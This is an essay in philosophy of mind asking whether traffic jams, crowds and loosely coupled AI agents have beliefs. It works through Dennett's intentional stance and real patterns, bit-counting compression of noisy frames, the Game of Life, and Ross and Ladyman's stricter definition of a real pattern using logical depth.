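# Do traffic jams and bot collectives have beliefs? Real patterns and the compression test

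## Why group beliefs can look too cheap

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, something that acts on beliefs and desires. This condition doesn't require a brain, and several philosophers have concluded that companies, governments and committees meet it much as people do. Critics object that crowds and traffic jams meet it too, so far too many groups would count as having minds. One reply is that we should attribute beliefs to a system only where doing so describes its behaviour in fewer bits than the best description that doesn't use beliefs.

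### Three ways to predict a chess program

The best-known version of this view comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) starts from the strategies, or "stances", that people use to predict what things will do. To predict a chess program on a phone from the physical stance, you would work out the physical state of the chip and use the laws of physics to derive which pixels will light up next. This would work in principle, but nobody could carry it out. From the design stance, you ignore the silicon and rely on what the programmers made the program to do. For example, you expect that tapping the button for a new game will return the pieces to their starting squares on any phone. From the intentional stance, you treat the program as a player who knows the position and wants to win, and you expect a move that such a player would have reason to make.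 In Dennett's version of the example, you predict that the program will leave your knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would lose it a rook later.

The intentional stance has rules for which beliefs and desires an interpreter may ascribe to a system. The interpreter ascribes the beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purposes. In practice, these are the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. The interpreter also ascribes the desires the system ought to have, which for people begin with survival, comfort and the absence of pain. The interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises downward as the evidence requires. A system can have false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each needs a special explanation of how the system came to have it.

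Predictions made from the intentional stance are often loose. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone using the stance may not be able to predict which of these a player will choose, but can rule out the rest, and Dennett counts that as a large part of the stance's power.

Interpretivism goes beyond this method and makes a claim about what belief is. For Dennett, to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He takes care to deny that this makes beliefs depend on the observer. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then predicts the system's behaviour is a matter of fact.

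He defends the point with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle. They foresee every finger movement of a broker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other finger movements, or another broker's voice, would also have been ways of ordering 500 shares, with the same effect on the market.

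Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete at prediction. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner talking on the telephone about her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts from those few sentences that a car will pull into the drive and two people will get out with a bottle in a paper bag. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to track an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The bit-counting reply concerns how much less information the Earthling needs.

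### From persons to companies

A rival theory, functionalism, ties beliefs to internal states that play the right causal roles. For example, evidence of rain produces a state that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to taking an umbrella. Interpretivists look only at what the whole system does or is disposed to do. According to Strohmaier's *Two theories of group agency* (2019), they hold that an entity has certain attitudes if and only if an ideal interpreter, with access to all the behavioural facts, would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing them. The interpreter has to be ideal because ordinary interpreters make mistakes and disagree, as Ritchie points out in a review of Deborah Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* (2015). Whether Ford believes that it should cut the price of its SUVs, for instance, should not depend on who is interpreting its behaviour.

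Once attributing beliefs and desires no longer depends on internal states, it is easy to extend them from persons to groups. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, begins with a robot that rolls up to fallen cylinders and sets them upright. An observer supposes that it can see the cylinders and wants them standing, knocks one over as a test, and watches the robot put it back up. Strohmaier applies the same test to a philosophy department's library team. If the team wants its books in order, a book left on the table should soon be back in its place on the shelf. If such predictions keep coming true, then for the interpretivist there is no further question about whether the team really has the desire.

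Tollefsen similarly argues that interpreting groups is, in words that Ritchie quotes, "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals". If we assume that the Ford Motor Company wants profits and knows what fuel costs, we can predict how it will respond to a rise in petrol prices while ignoring what individual managers do. Tollefsen means this literally, and argues in *Interpreting Organizations* that organisations have a rational point of view, from which they deliberate and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. She has in mind groups such as corporations, governments and research teams, which have a structure and a way of reaching decisions, and which outlast any particular set of members.

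Lars Moen disputes that ascribing agency even to these groups helps anyone predict them, because he thinks List and Pettit make too little of how members act strategically towards one another. If he is right, interpretivism about groups fails in its strongest case, and critics don't need the example of traffic jams to object to it.

### Who is the believer?

"The group believes it" can mean that all the members believe it or that there is a group agent that does, as Kocourek observes in *Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy*. We can call the first reading distributive ascription and the second, in which the group is one believer, collective ascription. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle that shows how easily the two are confused. People are sitting on the grass when it begins to rain, and they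 all run for shelter. "The crowd wanted to stay dry" is true only because each person wanted to stay dry.

Either reading can be true without the other. Suppose that every member of a philosophy department thinks it immoral to eat meat, but all keep quiet for fear of their colleagues. The distributive ascription is true, yet few would say that the department holds this view. Or suppose that politicians vote for a ban under pressure from their constituents, although none of them personally favours it. People may well ascribe to the group a belief that no member has. These examples have not settled the dispute. Defenders of the distributive reading can reply that the politicians merely voted, and according to the encyclopedia, Angelo Corlett has defended a distributive analysis against such examples.

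For interpretivists, success in ascribing beliefs to a group's members is no evidence that the group itself has beliefs, and vice versa. Someone who predicts that forty people in a park will run for the trees has interpreted forty individuals. To show that the crowd itself has beliefs, they would have to predict something by interpreting the crowd as a single thing with a point of view.

Strohmaier raises a further difficulty with a case of two committees that have exactly the same members. The members secretly hide alarm clocks around the department. Only one committee decided on the prank, but the outward behaviour of both is the same. Interpretivists can answer that the committee responsible would admit to it if questioned. Strohmaier then changes the case so that a coin toss settles which committee intends what, and the committees dissolve in the very act of forming their intentions,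 which leaves no disposition to admit anything. This objection is separate from the worry that interpretivism attributes minds too easily, and counting bits will not answer it, because a count over outward behaviour would use the same data for both committees.

### The objection

Dennett anticipated the worry that his account attributes minds too easily. He remarks that the lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that the lectern will stay where it is, and we would be right. The objection runs in the following steps, using the cases that matter for groups.

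1. If one can reliably predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, the system has beliefs.
2. One can reliably predict a traffic jam, or a crowd taken as a single thing, from the intentional stance.
3. So traffic jams and crowds have beliefs.
4. That is absurd, at least for traffic jams.

The argument is valid as far as step 3, so anyone who accepts step 4 has to give up or amend one of the two premises. The premise about jams and crowds is not hard to support. Many jams drift backwards up the road, towards the oncoming cars, as one would expect if the jam wanted to go on existing and knew that its supply of cars came from behind. Strohmaier notes that one can roughly predict humanity's behaviour by ascribing to it the intention to raise the global temperature. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into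 second-best paths. The electrician's advice to give it a more obvious path was a sound way to protect a water pump. *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?* (2017) raises the possibility that Tollefsen's reasoning, which relies on how people ordinarily talk, also extends to superhuman agents.

One could also deny that it is absurd to credit a traffic jam with beliefs. Dennett partly takes this view when he grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, though he calls it as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. On this view, beliefs become richer and more definite as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, and there is no sharp line at which they begin. This creates a problem for defenders of group agency, because if Ford has beliefs only in the sense that a jam does, it is hard to see why anyone should hold Ford responsible for acting on them.

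So interpretivists have mostly looked for restrictions. List and Pettit require that attitudes track the facts, cohere with one another and lead to fitting action. This rules out humanity, which also closes coal plants and so acts against its supposed intention. It works less well for very simple systems, which do too little to contradict any attitudes we ascribe to them. The lectern never acts against its supposed desire, and a jam even responds to changes around it. Tollefsen, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, adds that an agent must produce language that others can interpret. This rules out jams, but it also rules out the birds and fish on which Dennett says the strategy works, and it does little to exclude software agents that produce text all day.

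Bruno Mölder, another interpretivist, appeals to common sense, according to which people have beliefs and tables don't. But Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, lists markets and even mobs among the groups to which people routinely attribute beliefs. Common sense is therefore part of the reason group minds seemed too easy to come by.

### The compression reply

Dennett's own answer about the lectern is more promising. The intentional stance adds no predictive power there, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. But Dennett also sees that a good engineer can predict a thermostat without any talk of belief, and that a good enough physicist could do the same for a human being. Whether something is a believer would then seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett finds that intolerable, so he needs a way to compare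 descriptions that does not depend on who is using them.

The compression reply amends the premise that interpretability suffices for belief by requiring that the interpretation also shorten the description of what the system did. We can describe a record of the system's behaviour by stating some beliefs and desires, letting the reader derive the behaviour from them, and listing whatever they get wrong. We can also use the rival description, the best one available without beliefs or goals, and list its errors. The system counts as a believer only if the description in terms of beliefs is shorter, errors included. The idea draws on Dennett's later notion of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item listing. For the lectern, the rival description is "it stays where it is", which is shorter than any description that gives it beliefs about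 the centre of the civilised world. For a jam or a crowd, the answer is less obvious, and someone has to compare the lengths of the two descriptions.

Three kinds of system make good test cases because they have many parts and no obvious leader. A traffic wave is a band of slow, dense traffic that travels backwards along a road while its cars move forwards. A crowd is made up of people with their own beliefs, and observers often describe its movements as if the crowd had a single purpose. Loosely coupled AI agents influence one another through messages or shared files, but have no common controller or plan.

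## Dennett's test: a pattern is real if it shortens the description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett looked for a middle position on beliefs. Many philosophers have thought that either beliefs are real states of the brain or talk of them is a mistake that neuroscience will one day correct. Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but physicists take it seriously because it sums up real forces. Other points are just as well defined but useless, such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. To separate useful abstractions from useless ones, he turned to a much simpler kind of pattern, made of printed dots.

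### Five black bars

Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, a pattern he calls "bar code". His program changed some dots at random. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F is so noisy that nobody could see the bars.

To decide whether bar code is really there in a frame, Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send the frame to someone else. The sender can always use the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. This takes 900 bits and works for any frame. If there is a shorter way to send exactly the same dots, the frame has a pattern. Otherwise it is random, by a definition Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if the smallest program that produces it has about as many bits as the series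 itself.

We can shorten the description of frame D by stating the pattern and adding "except for dots 57, 88" and so on. This saves more when there are fewer exceptions. Dennett gives no figures, but we can calculate them if we take the noise level to be the share of dots with the wrong colour.

The simplest method is to give the position of each wrong dot. A number between 1 and 900 takes 10 bits, so at 1% noise the nine wrong dots cost 90 bits. Some of these bits are wasted, because the order of the list doesn't matter. Nine positions can appear in 362,880 different orders, and a code that treats all of these as the same list saves about 18 bits. The most economical code numbers all the possible sets of wrong dots and sends only the number of the right set. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, this costs approximately

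900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about whether a given dot is wrong. It is 0 when no dots are wrong and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of them are.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits if we give each position | Bits with the best code | Saving against the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
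| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

These savings are slightly too high because the sender also has to state the pattern. If both sides already share a code for vertical stripes, stating the width of the stripes and the colour of the first one takes about 8 bits. At 25% noise, describing the bar code this way still saves well over 100 bits, but only with the best code. Listing the positions of the wrong dots in frame A would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map. At 50% noise there is nothing left to save, and stating the pattern makes the description a little longer than the bit map. Dennett says the same of frame F.

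A pattern can be real even if the sender doesn't know the best code for it. Dennett requires only that there be a description "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". He imagines cutting frame B into groups of four dots and writing each group as one digit in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits. The bars are ten dots wide, so they would fall across the groups in different ways, and the digits would look random to most readers. People's eyes and training affect whether they notice a pattern, but not whether a shorter description exists. Expert chess players, for example, remember a position from a real game far better than pieces scattered over the board, while beginners find both equally hard to remember.

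One shorter description proves that data have a pattern, but there is no general way to prove that they have none. As Gładziejewski (2025) notes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, the length of the shortest program for a string is not computable. The noise in frame F, for example, came from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Anyone who knew that program and its starting value could reproduce the frame in far fewer than 900 bits. By Dennett's own criterion, then, F contains a real pattern, although nobody would find it by listing exceptions to bar code. This fits poorly with his remark that an "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction.

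### Why a name is not a compression

Dennett requires in a footnote that any names used for the frames belong to an entirely general system of description. This rules out sending just the letter "F", which would take 3 bits because there are only six frames to choose from. A system that can name all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots needs 900 bits in the worst case, the same as the bit map. The 3-bit names work only because the receiver already has copies of the six frames, and sending those as bit maps would have taken 5,400 bits.

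The same kind of counting shows that a frame is unlikely to pass the test by luck. Fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the bit map, so any code fixed in advance can shorten fewer than one frame in a thousand by that much.

An interpreter of a crowd could also cheat by putting a name in place of a description. "The crowd wanted to do what it did" is short, but "what it did" is just a name for the record of the crowd's behaviour, and the receiver would need the whole record to know what the name stands for.

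### Living with noise

Dennett distinguishes three attitudes towards noise. Someone who cares about every dot will describe frame A as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not which dots are wrong, will call it bar code with 25% noise and count A and C as the same pattern. Someone who ignores the noise will just call it bar code. A copy-editor goes further and removes the noise, turning a misspelt sentence into the one the author meant.

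The comparison with the bit map is fair only under the exact attitude, because only then does the receiver get the same 900 dots. "Bar code with 50% noise" is as short as "bar code with 1% noise", yet it gives the receiver no information about any particular dot. This is why errors count in the compression reply, even though people usually tolerate them when they use beliefs and desires in daily life.

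Dennett illustrates the value of tolerating errors with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern, such as a bar code in a noisy frame, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only, say, 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would have lost his money betting on it if it were an illusion.

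Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and both men bet a dollar on each dot at even odds. Jones then gains 50 cents per bet on average, and Brown gains 90. But if Brown needs twice as long to work out each prediction, Jones can make two bets for every one of Brown's and earn a dollar in the time Brown earns 90 cents. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Which one a gambler should use depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation he can do. Other animals face the same choice. In an example Dennett takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are.

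We could rank the two patterns by counting bits. Over 900 dots, specifying Jones's errors takes 730 bits and specifying Brown's takes 258, so Brown has the shorter description if the extra detail in his pattern takes fewer than 472 bits to state. Dennett would still consider Jones's pattern just as real, because he compares each pattern with the bit map, not with the other patterns in the data.

This makes his test weaker than the one the compression reply needs. Describing Dennett's lectern in terms of its supposed beliefs is silly, but that description is shorter than a minute-by-minute record of where the lectern was. Describing a jam as wanting to survive may also be shorter than listing the positions of all the cars. Both would count as believers if a belief description only had to be shorter than the bit map, so the compression reply requires it to be compared with the best rival description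 instead.

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, James McAllister (2026) argues that compression can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data can be written as any pattern plus a remainder, and whether the pattern compresses the data depends on the remainder, which other causes have produced. He imagines two experiments in which the same structure produces the same pattern. In the second, he arranges the other causes so that a bogus pattern, which nothing produced, gives the shorter description, and the test picks the wrong pattern. He concludes that we should treat every pattern in data as evidence of some structure in the world.

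The example is a weaker objection than it seems. The bogus pattern would compress the new data well only if the other causes produced something close to it, and then it would no longer be a pattern without a cause. But McAllister is right that the test's result applies only to a particular set of data. Someone's beliefs might leave a clear pattern in a year of their behaviour but none in an hour when they are delirious.

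McAllister makes a similar complaint about prediction. He argues that a pattern that fits new data less well than the old is still there, with more noise, and that any limit on the noise allowed would be arbitrary. Jones and Brown suggest an answer, at least for patterns that people use to make predictions. A gambler betting on black and white dots does no better than chance once the error rate reaches 50%, and that limit is not a convention.

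### A chess player made of dots

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict every later state without error.

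Some groups of cells persist as recognizable patterns. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. Another group, an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Individual cells only turn on and off in place, but at the level of gliders, an object travels across the grid. We can predict that after 400 ticks the glider will be a hundred cells further along the diagonal, without working out any of the cells in between, as long as nothing gets in its way.

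Gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites a calculation by the writer William Poundstone that a version able to reproduce itself would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about 3 kilometres across.

An observer who didn't suspect that the dots formed a computer playing chess would see only flickering dots. One who did could predict what the machine would do from its program, without tracking gliders. They could go further and adopt the intentional stance, asking what White's best move is. If it is for the rook to take the queen, they can predict that the stream of gliders representing that move will appear next. They may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But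 to avoid that risk, they would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

### Fewer bits or less work

Dennett calls the scale of compression here "stupendous", but he is comparing two amounts of calculation. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* also mentions data compression and reduced information processing together, as benefits of describing a system at a high level. These benefits are different, and in the Game of Life a description can provide one without the other.

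A bit map of 10¹³ cells over 300,000 ticks would need 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. The starting state, the rule and the number of ticks are enough to reproduce the whole history, and they take only about 10¹³ bits. So the physical stance already shortens the history 300,000 times, with no errors to list. If the receiver wants every cell, a chess description can't shorten it further, because "White wants to win" doesn't specify which cells are on. The receiver could also work out the chess from the starting state and the rule, but the chess description saves them some 3 × 10¹⁸ applications of the rule.

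The intentional stance does save bits if the receiver only wants the moves. Dennett remarks that in chess the stance can usually eliminate only 90% of the legal moves. If the machine always chooses from the remaining tenth, a sender who uses the stance needs about 3.3 fewer bits per move (log₂ 10) than one who has to pick from all the legal moves. Over a game in which each side makes 40 moves, the saving is about 266 bits. A sender who had the machine's program could save even more over enough games, because the program determines every move, although the program itself would take many bits to state.

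The interpreter also needs a scheme that relates streams of gliders to chess moves, and stating it adds bits to the description. If the same scheme works for every move, the interpreter states it only once, so it adds few bits per move over a long game. If it needed a new clause for each move, it would shorten the description no more than a list of names would. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be.

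It matters which of the two savings we count. The number of bits in a description is the same for everyone who uses the same code, but the value of saving work depends on the observer. The Martian physicists may gain nothing from it, so counting it would bring back the observer-dependence Dennett wanted to avoid. Yet counting only bits leaves out much of what makes the intentional stance useful to creatures like us. Gładziejewski asks separately how much detail a description loses, how accurately it predicts and how much computation it takes to use. Don Ross and James Ladyman include computing time in the test itself, through a measure called logical depth.

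Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading model. It has a lowest level with a finite number of cells, each either on or off, so it is clear what belongs in the bit map. A glider also shows up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists detect real objects in several independent ways. People and crowds have no agreed bit map. We could record the positions of their bodies, their speech or the firing of their neurons, and a description that shortens one of these records might not shorten the others.

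### Mild realism

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He holds that beliefs are real because describing people in terms of beliefs picks out a pattern in their behaviour that lets us predict it reliably and with little effort. He defends this view against philosophers who are more realist about beliefs than he is and against those who are less so.

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also exists in the brain, as sentences in an inner "language of thought". On his view, behaviour is like a frame that a program prints as perfect bars and then covers with noise. Dennett answers with a second set of frames, which he made in almost the reverse order. He began with black dots scattered around evenly spaced centres, so the bars had no sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random and gave all three dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp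 bars gradually emerged. Some edges are a dot or so out of place, but it can still be reasonable to describe the result as bar code. In the same way, many small processes in the brain could add up to behaviour that fits a pattern of beliefs, without any inner sentences. If so, a group's lack of a brain with sentences in it is no objection to group beliefs.

Paul Churchland agreed that we predict each other very well by ascribing beliefs, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett granted that a description of every neuron would explain some of what we now treat as noise, but said it would be close to a bit map and far too laborious to use. He didn't rule out that someone would find a better general system, but he offered to take bets against it.

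Dennett presents Richard Rorty as holding that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. He asks how Rorty would distinguish the intentional stance from astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. Dennett's own answer is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others.

One may still wonder what the word "real" adds. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, uses Dennett's idea to explain how there can be fluids in a world of atoms. But he points out in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024) that a scientist who calls useful patterns real does nothing differently from one who simply uses them. Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful fictions. He thinks his view is clearer than either label.

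### Two interpreters of Ella

Jones and Brown can also disagree about a person. Dennett supposes that each has a full account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, including specific claims about her, such as that she thinks she should get her queen out early in chess. The two accounts agree in outline but differ in places. When both men make the same prediction and it fails, they attribute the failure to noise. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and there may be no regularity in these successes that either could use to improve his account.

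They may even disagree about something momentous. Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett argues that this need not mean Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can treat his failure as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. The evidence would have shifted in favour of Brown's prediction in the last seconds. To foresee this any earlier, an observer would have had to study physical details that both interpreters had agreed to ignore.

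Counting bits supports Dennett here, perhaps uncomfortably. If Jones had put the chance of Ella's suicide at one in a thousand, her death would add about 10 bits to his list of errors. He could make up for that with slightly better predictions of what she orders for dinner, because the count doesn't measure how much an event matters.

But some interpretations are wrong. Someone might insist that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and so didn't mean to die. They would then have to explain why she thought so, and Dennett expects such a defence to grow more far-fetched at every step. It would also grow longer, until it added more bits to the description than it removed.

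Donald Davidson also held that beliefs are patterns in what people do. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because the two accounts of Ella lead to different predictions, which the two scales never do. He concludes that one person's behaviour can contain two different, equally real patterns, and that there may be no deeper fact about which one contains the person's real beliefs.

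Both accounts shorten the record of Ella's behaviour, so she is a believer even though it remains open what she believes. Similarly, we might have good reason to say that a committee has beliefs while two equally good accounts disagree about what they are. If one account were shorter overall once its errors are counted, a defender of the compression reply could go further than Dennett and prefer it. But the reply needs only one belief description that beats the rival.

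## Ross and Ladyman's stricter test

Dennett devised his test to settle a dispute about beliefs. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, wanted to use it to say what exists in general, from electrons to economies. The comparison with the bit map is too permissive for that purpose, as the lectern example showed. In 2000 Ross added the requirement that a real pattern track something an observer would otherwise lose. He and James Ladyman made this requirement stricter in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). The compression reply uses their idea that a belief description has to do better than a rival description.

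### Ross's two conditions

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, quotes Ross's version in full. It has two conditions. First, the pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, meaning that it predicts data beyond those in which it was found. Second, the pattern must encode information about some structure more efficiently than the bit map does, and the structure must have an aspect that an observer from at least one of those perspectives can't track without the pattern.

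Dennett's Martians illustrate the last part of the test. If they follow only the particles, they miss what different brokers' orders have in common, which the description "an order for 500 shares" tracks.

For Ross, a thing exists if it stays distinguishable long enough that some physically possible detector could measure it, even if nobody occupies the perspective. Champagne compares this with the American philosopher Charles Peirce's remark about an atom that weighs nothing at one instant and a ton at the next, and leaps between places without passing through the space between them. Peirce thought such a jumble would not make up an existing thing.

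Ross's earlier definition is weak because a pattern has to pass the test from only one perspective. Dennett's electrician said that lightning wants the best way to ground. Someone who knew nothing about electricity might have no other way to predict where lightning will strike, so from that person's perspective the lightning's desires track something that would otherwise be lost. Ross could answer that ignorance is not part of a perspective, but then he would have to say what is. The 2007 definition avoids the problem by comparing patterns with each other, regardless of what any observer knows.

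### The definition of 2007

Ladyman and Ross require three things of a real pattern, although they put the last two into a single condition:

1. The pattern is projectible.
2. It has a model that gives information about some set of data, and does so with less logical depth than the bit map of those data.
3. No physically possible device could calculate the same data from another real pattern of lower depth.

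Suñé and Martínez explain these terms in *Real patterns and indispensability*. One thing projects another if we can calculate the second entirely from the first. For example, the positions and velocities of the planets today project their positions next year. A pattern that makes such calculations possible, such as a law of gravity, is projectible if it also works for many unobserved cases. Ladyman and Ross add this requirement to exclude a computer that just follows the rule "given this input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez doubt that this requirement is enough, because someone could combine a thousand such rules into one table that handles a thousand inputs. They instead require the program doing the calculation to be very short, so that it has no room for a table. This would also stop an interpreter from "predicting" a crowd with a long list of what the crowd does in each situation.

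The definition mentions models because computers work on strings of symbols, and because sometimes a model is all we have, as with the interior of the Sun. The model has to give only some information about the data. Biologists study CpG islands, for instance, which are stretches of DNA where the base C is unusually often followed by G. Nobody could reconstruct a genome from knowing where these islands are, but the knowledge shortens the description of the genome. We can write the saving as

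K(D) − K(D|P),

where K(D) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints them when it can use the pattern P as an input.

A physically possible device is one that could exist and obtain the information it needs under the laws of physics. A pattern would not count if using it required faster-than-light signals. Ladyman explains that the definition refers to perspectives because agents inside the world use theories to describe parts of it. These agents need a channel for receiving information, and they can't include a complete description of themselves in their models.

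### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of some data as the number of steps a computer needs to produce them from their shortest description, or from one nearly as short. Three examples show how depth differs from the length of the description.

| Data | Shortest description | Steps to produce the data |
|---|---|---|
| A million tosses of a fair coin | About a million bits | About a million |
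| "01" printed half a million times | A few hundred bits at most | About a million |
| The last frame of Dennett's chess-playing Game of Life | At most about 10¹³ bits | About 3 × 10¹⁸ |

Data are deep when they result from a long calculation. The coin tosses have a long description and the repeated digits a short one, but both are shallow because the computer only has to print them. The last frame of the Game of Life is deep, unless there is a shortcut to applying the rule cell by cell.

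According to Suñé and Martínez, John Collier, who co-wrote the book's main chapter on real patterns, had already argued for logical depth as a measure of physical complexity. Logical depth suits a theory that starts from Dennett's examples, because the chess description in the Game of Life mainly saves work, and a count of steps measures that saving. The count is also the same for every observer, including Dennett's Martians, who would still have to do 3 × 10¹⁸ steps even though they might not mind doing them.

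Suñé and Martínez nonetheless call the choice of depth idiosyncratic. Nearly everyone else who writes about real patterns, including Dennett, measures descriptions by their length. Suñé and Martínez rewrite the definition in terms of length and say that anyone who prefers depth can put it back. The compression reply also counts bits, so it keeps the structure of Ladyman and Ross's test but uses length instead of depth.

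### What the last clause adds

The third requirement removes the lectern's supposed beliefs, because "it stays where it is" predicts everything that they predict and needs less computing.

The same clause disqualifies a pattern only if another pattern that predicts the same things has lower depth. So it doesn't remove the patterns of other sciences just because physics could in principle predict whatever they predict. The ideal gas laws describe a gas with three quantities: pressure, volume and temperature. Wallace considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across, which contains about 10²⁴ atoms. Describing it atom by atom takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. Someone who had all these numbers could calculate the pressure, but only with vastly more work, so the atoms don't make the gas redundant.

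The gas laws are economical but inexact. Ladyman points out that Boyle's law, that pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, holds only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly. He says the patterns scientists find are usually lossy in this way, since we can use them to recover the underlying system's behaviour only roughly or with some probability. The compression reply weighs such errors against the saving by counting both in bits, but the clause itself includes no method for weighing them.

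### Rainforest realism

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we should accept the existence of whatever our best scientific theory has to refer to. He hoped that this would include only physical objects and sets of them, a sparse world that he compared to a desert landscape. Ladyman and Ross call their view rainforest realism. They hold that every real pattern exists, at whatever scale science finds it. In Ross's phrase, there are real patterns "all the way down", and the view counts both electrons and markets among them.

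Champagne uses this against Paul Churchland's expectation that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs. Explaining behaviour by beliefs leaves a lot of noise, and someone who wants a complete account might reject beliefs for that reason. Astronomers accept a similar loss of detail when they use Newton's laws to compress the positions of the planets instead of listing every one. If noise disqualified a description, we would have to give up physics too. Champagne adds that "the Sun sets in the west" picks out a real pattern just as "the Earth orbits the Sun" does.

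What exists also depends on the spatial and temporal scale we consider. Ladyman notes that the best vacuum made in a laboratory contains more atoms per cubic centimetre than some of the gas clouds astronomers study. Whether a region contains a gas therefore depends on how large a region we consider. At very high temperatures there are no chemical compounds, because electrons have too much energy to stay bound to nuclei. Boundaries can also be vague. The number of tectonic plates depends on exactly how we define them, although geologists agree about the major ones.

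This doesn't make existence a matter of choice, because, as Ladyman observes, the world limits which descriptions work. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell said that we can call any body, even a planet, a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter for our purposes. But classical mechanics is useless for predicting how electrons behave, whatever our purposes are.

On this view, jams, markets and persons may all exist. We won't find a traffic jam by watching three cars for a second, but if we watch five hundred cars for ten minutes, we may find a band of slow traffic that persists while cars join and leave it. Galaxies persist in a similar way as stars form and die within them. The jam is therefore not just the sum of its cars, which changes whenever a car leaves. Wallace similarly treats a fluid as a pattern in how its atoms behave, rather than simply all the atoms taken together,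 because the fluid is continuous and the atoms are scattered through empty space.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives a social example in Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010), *Protecting rainforest realism*, a symposium on the book. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described modern economies without mentioning individuals. It makes no difference to the economy who buys a packet of cigarettes, as long as somebody does. Humphreys adds that individuals remain indispensable elsewhere, as when a man is grateful to the particular person who saved his life. A rainforest realist can accept both points, because the descriptions of the market and of the grateful man track different things.

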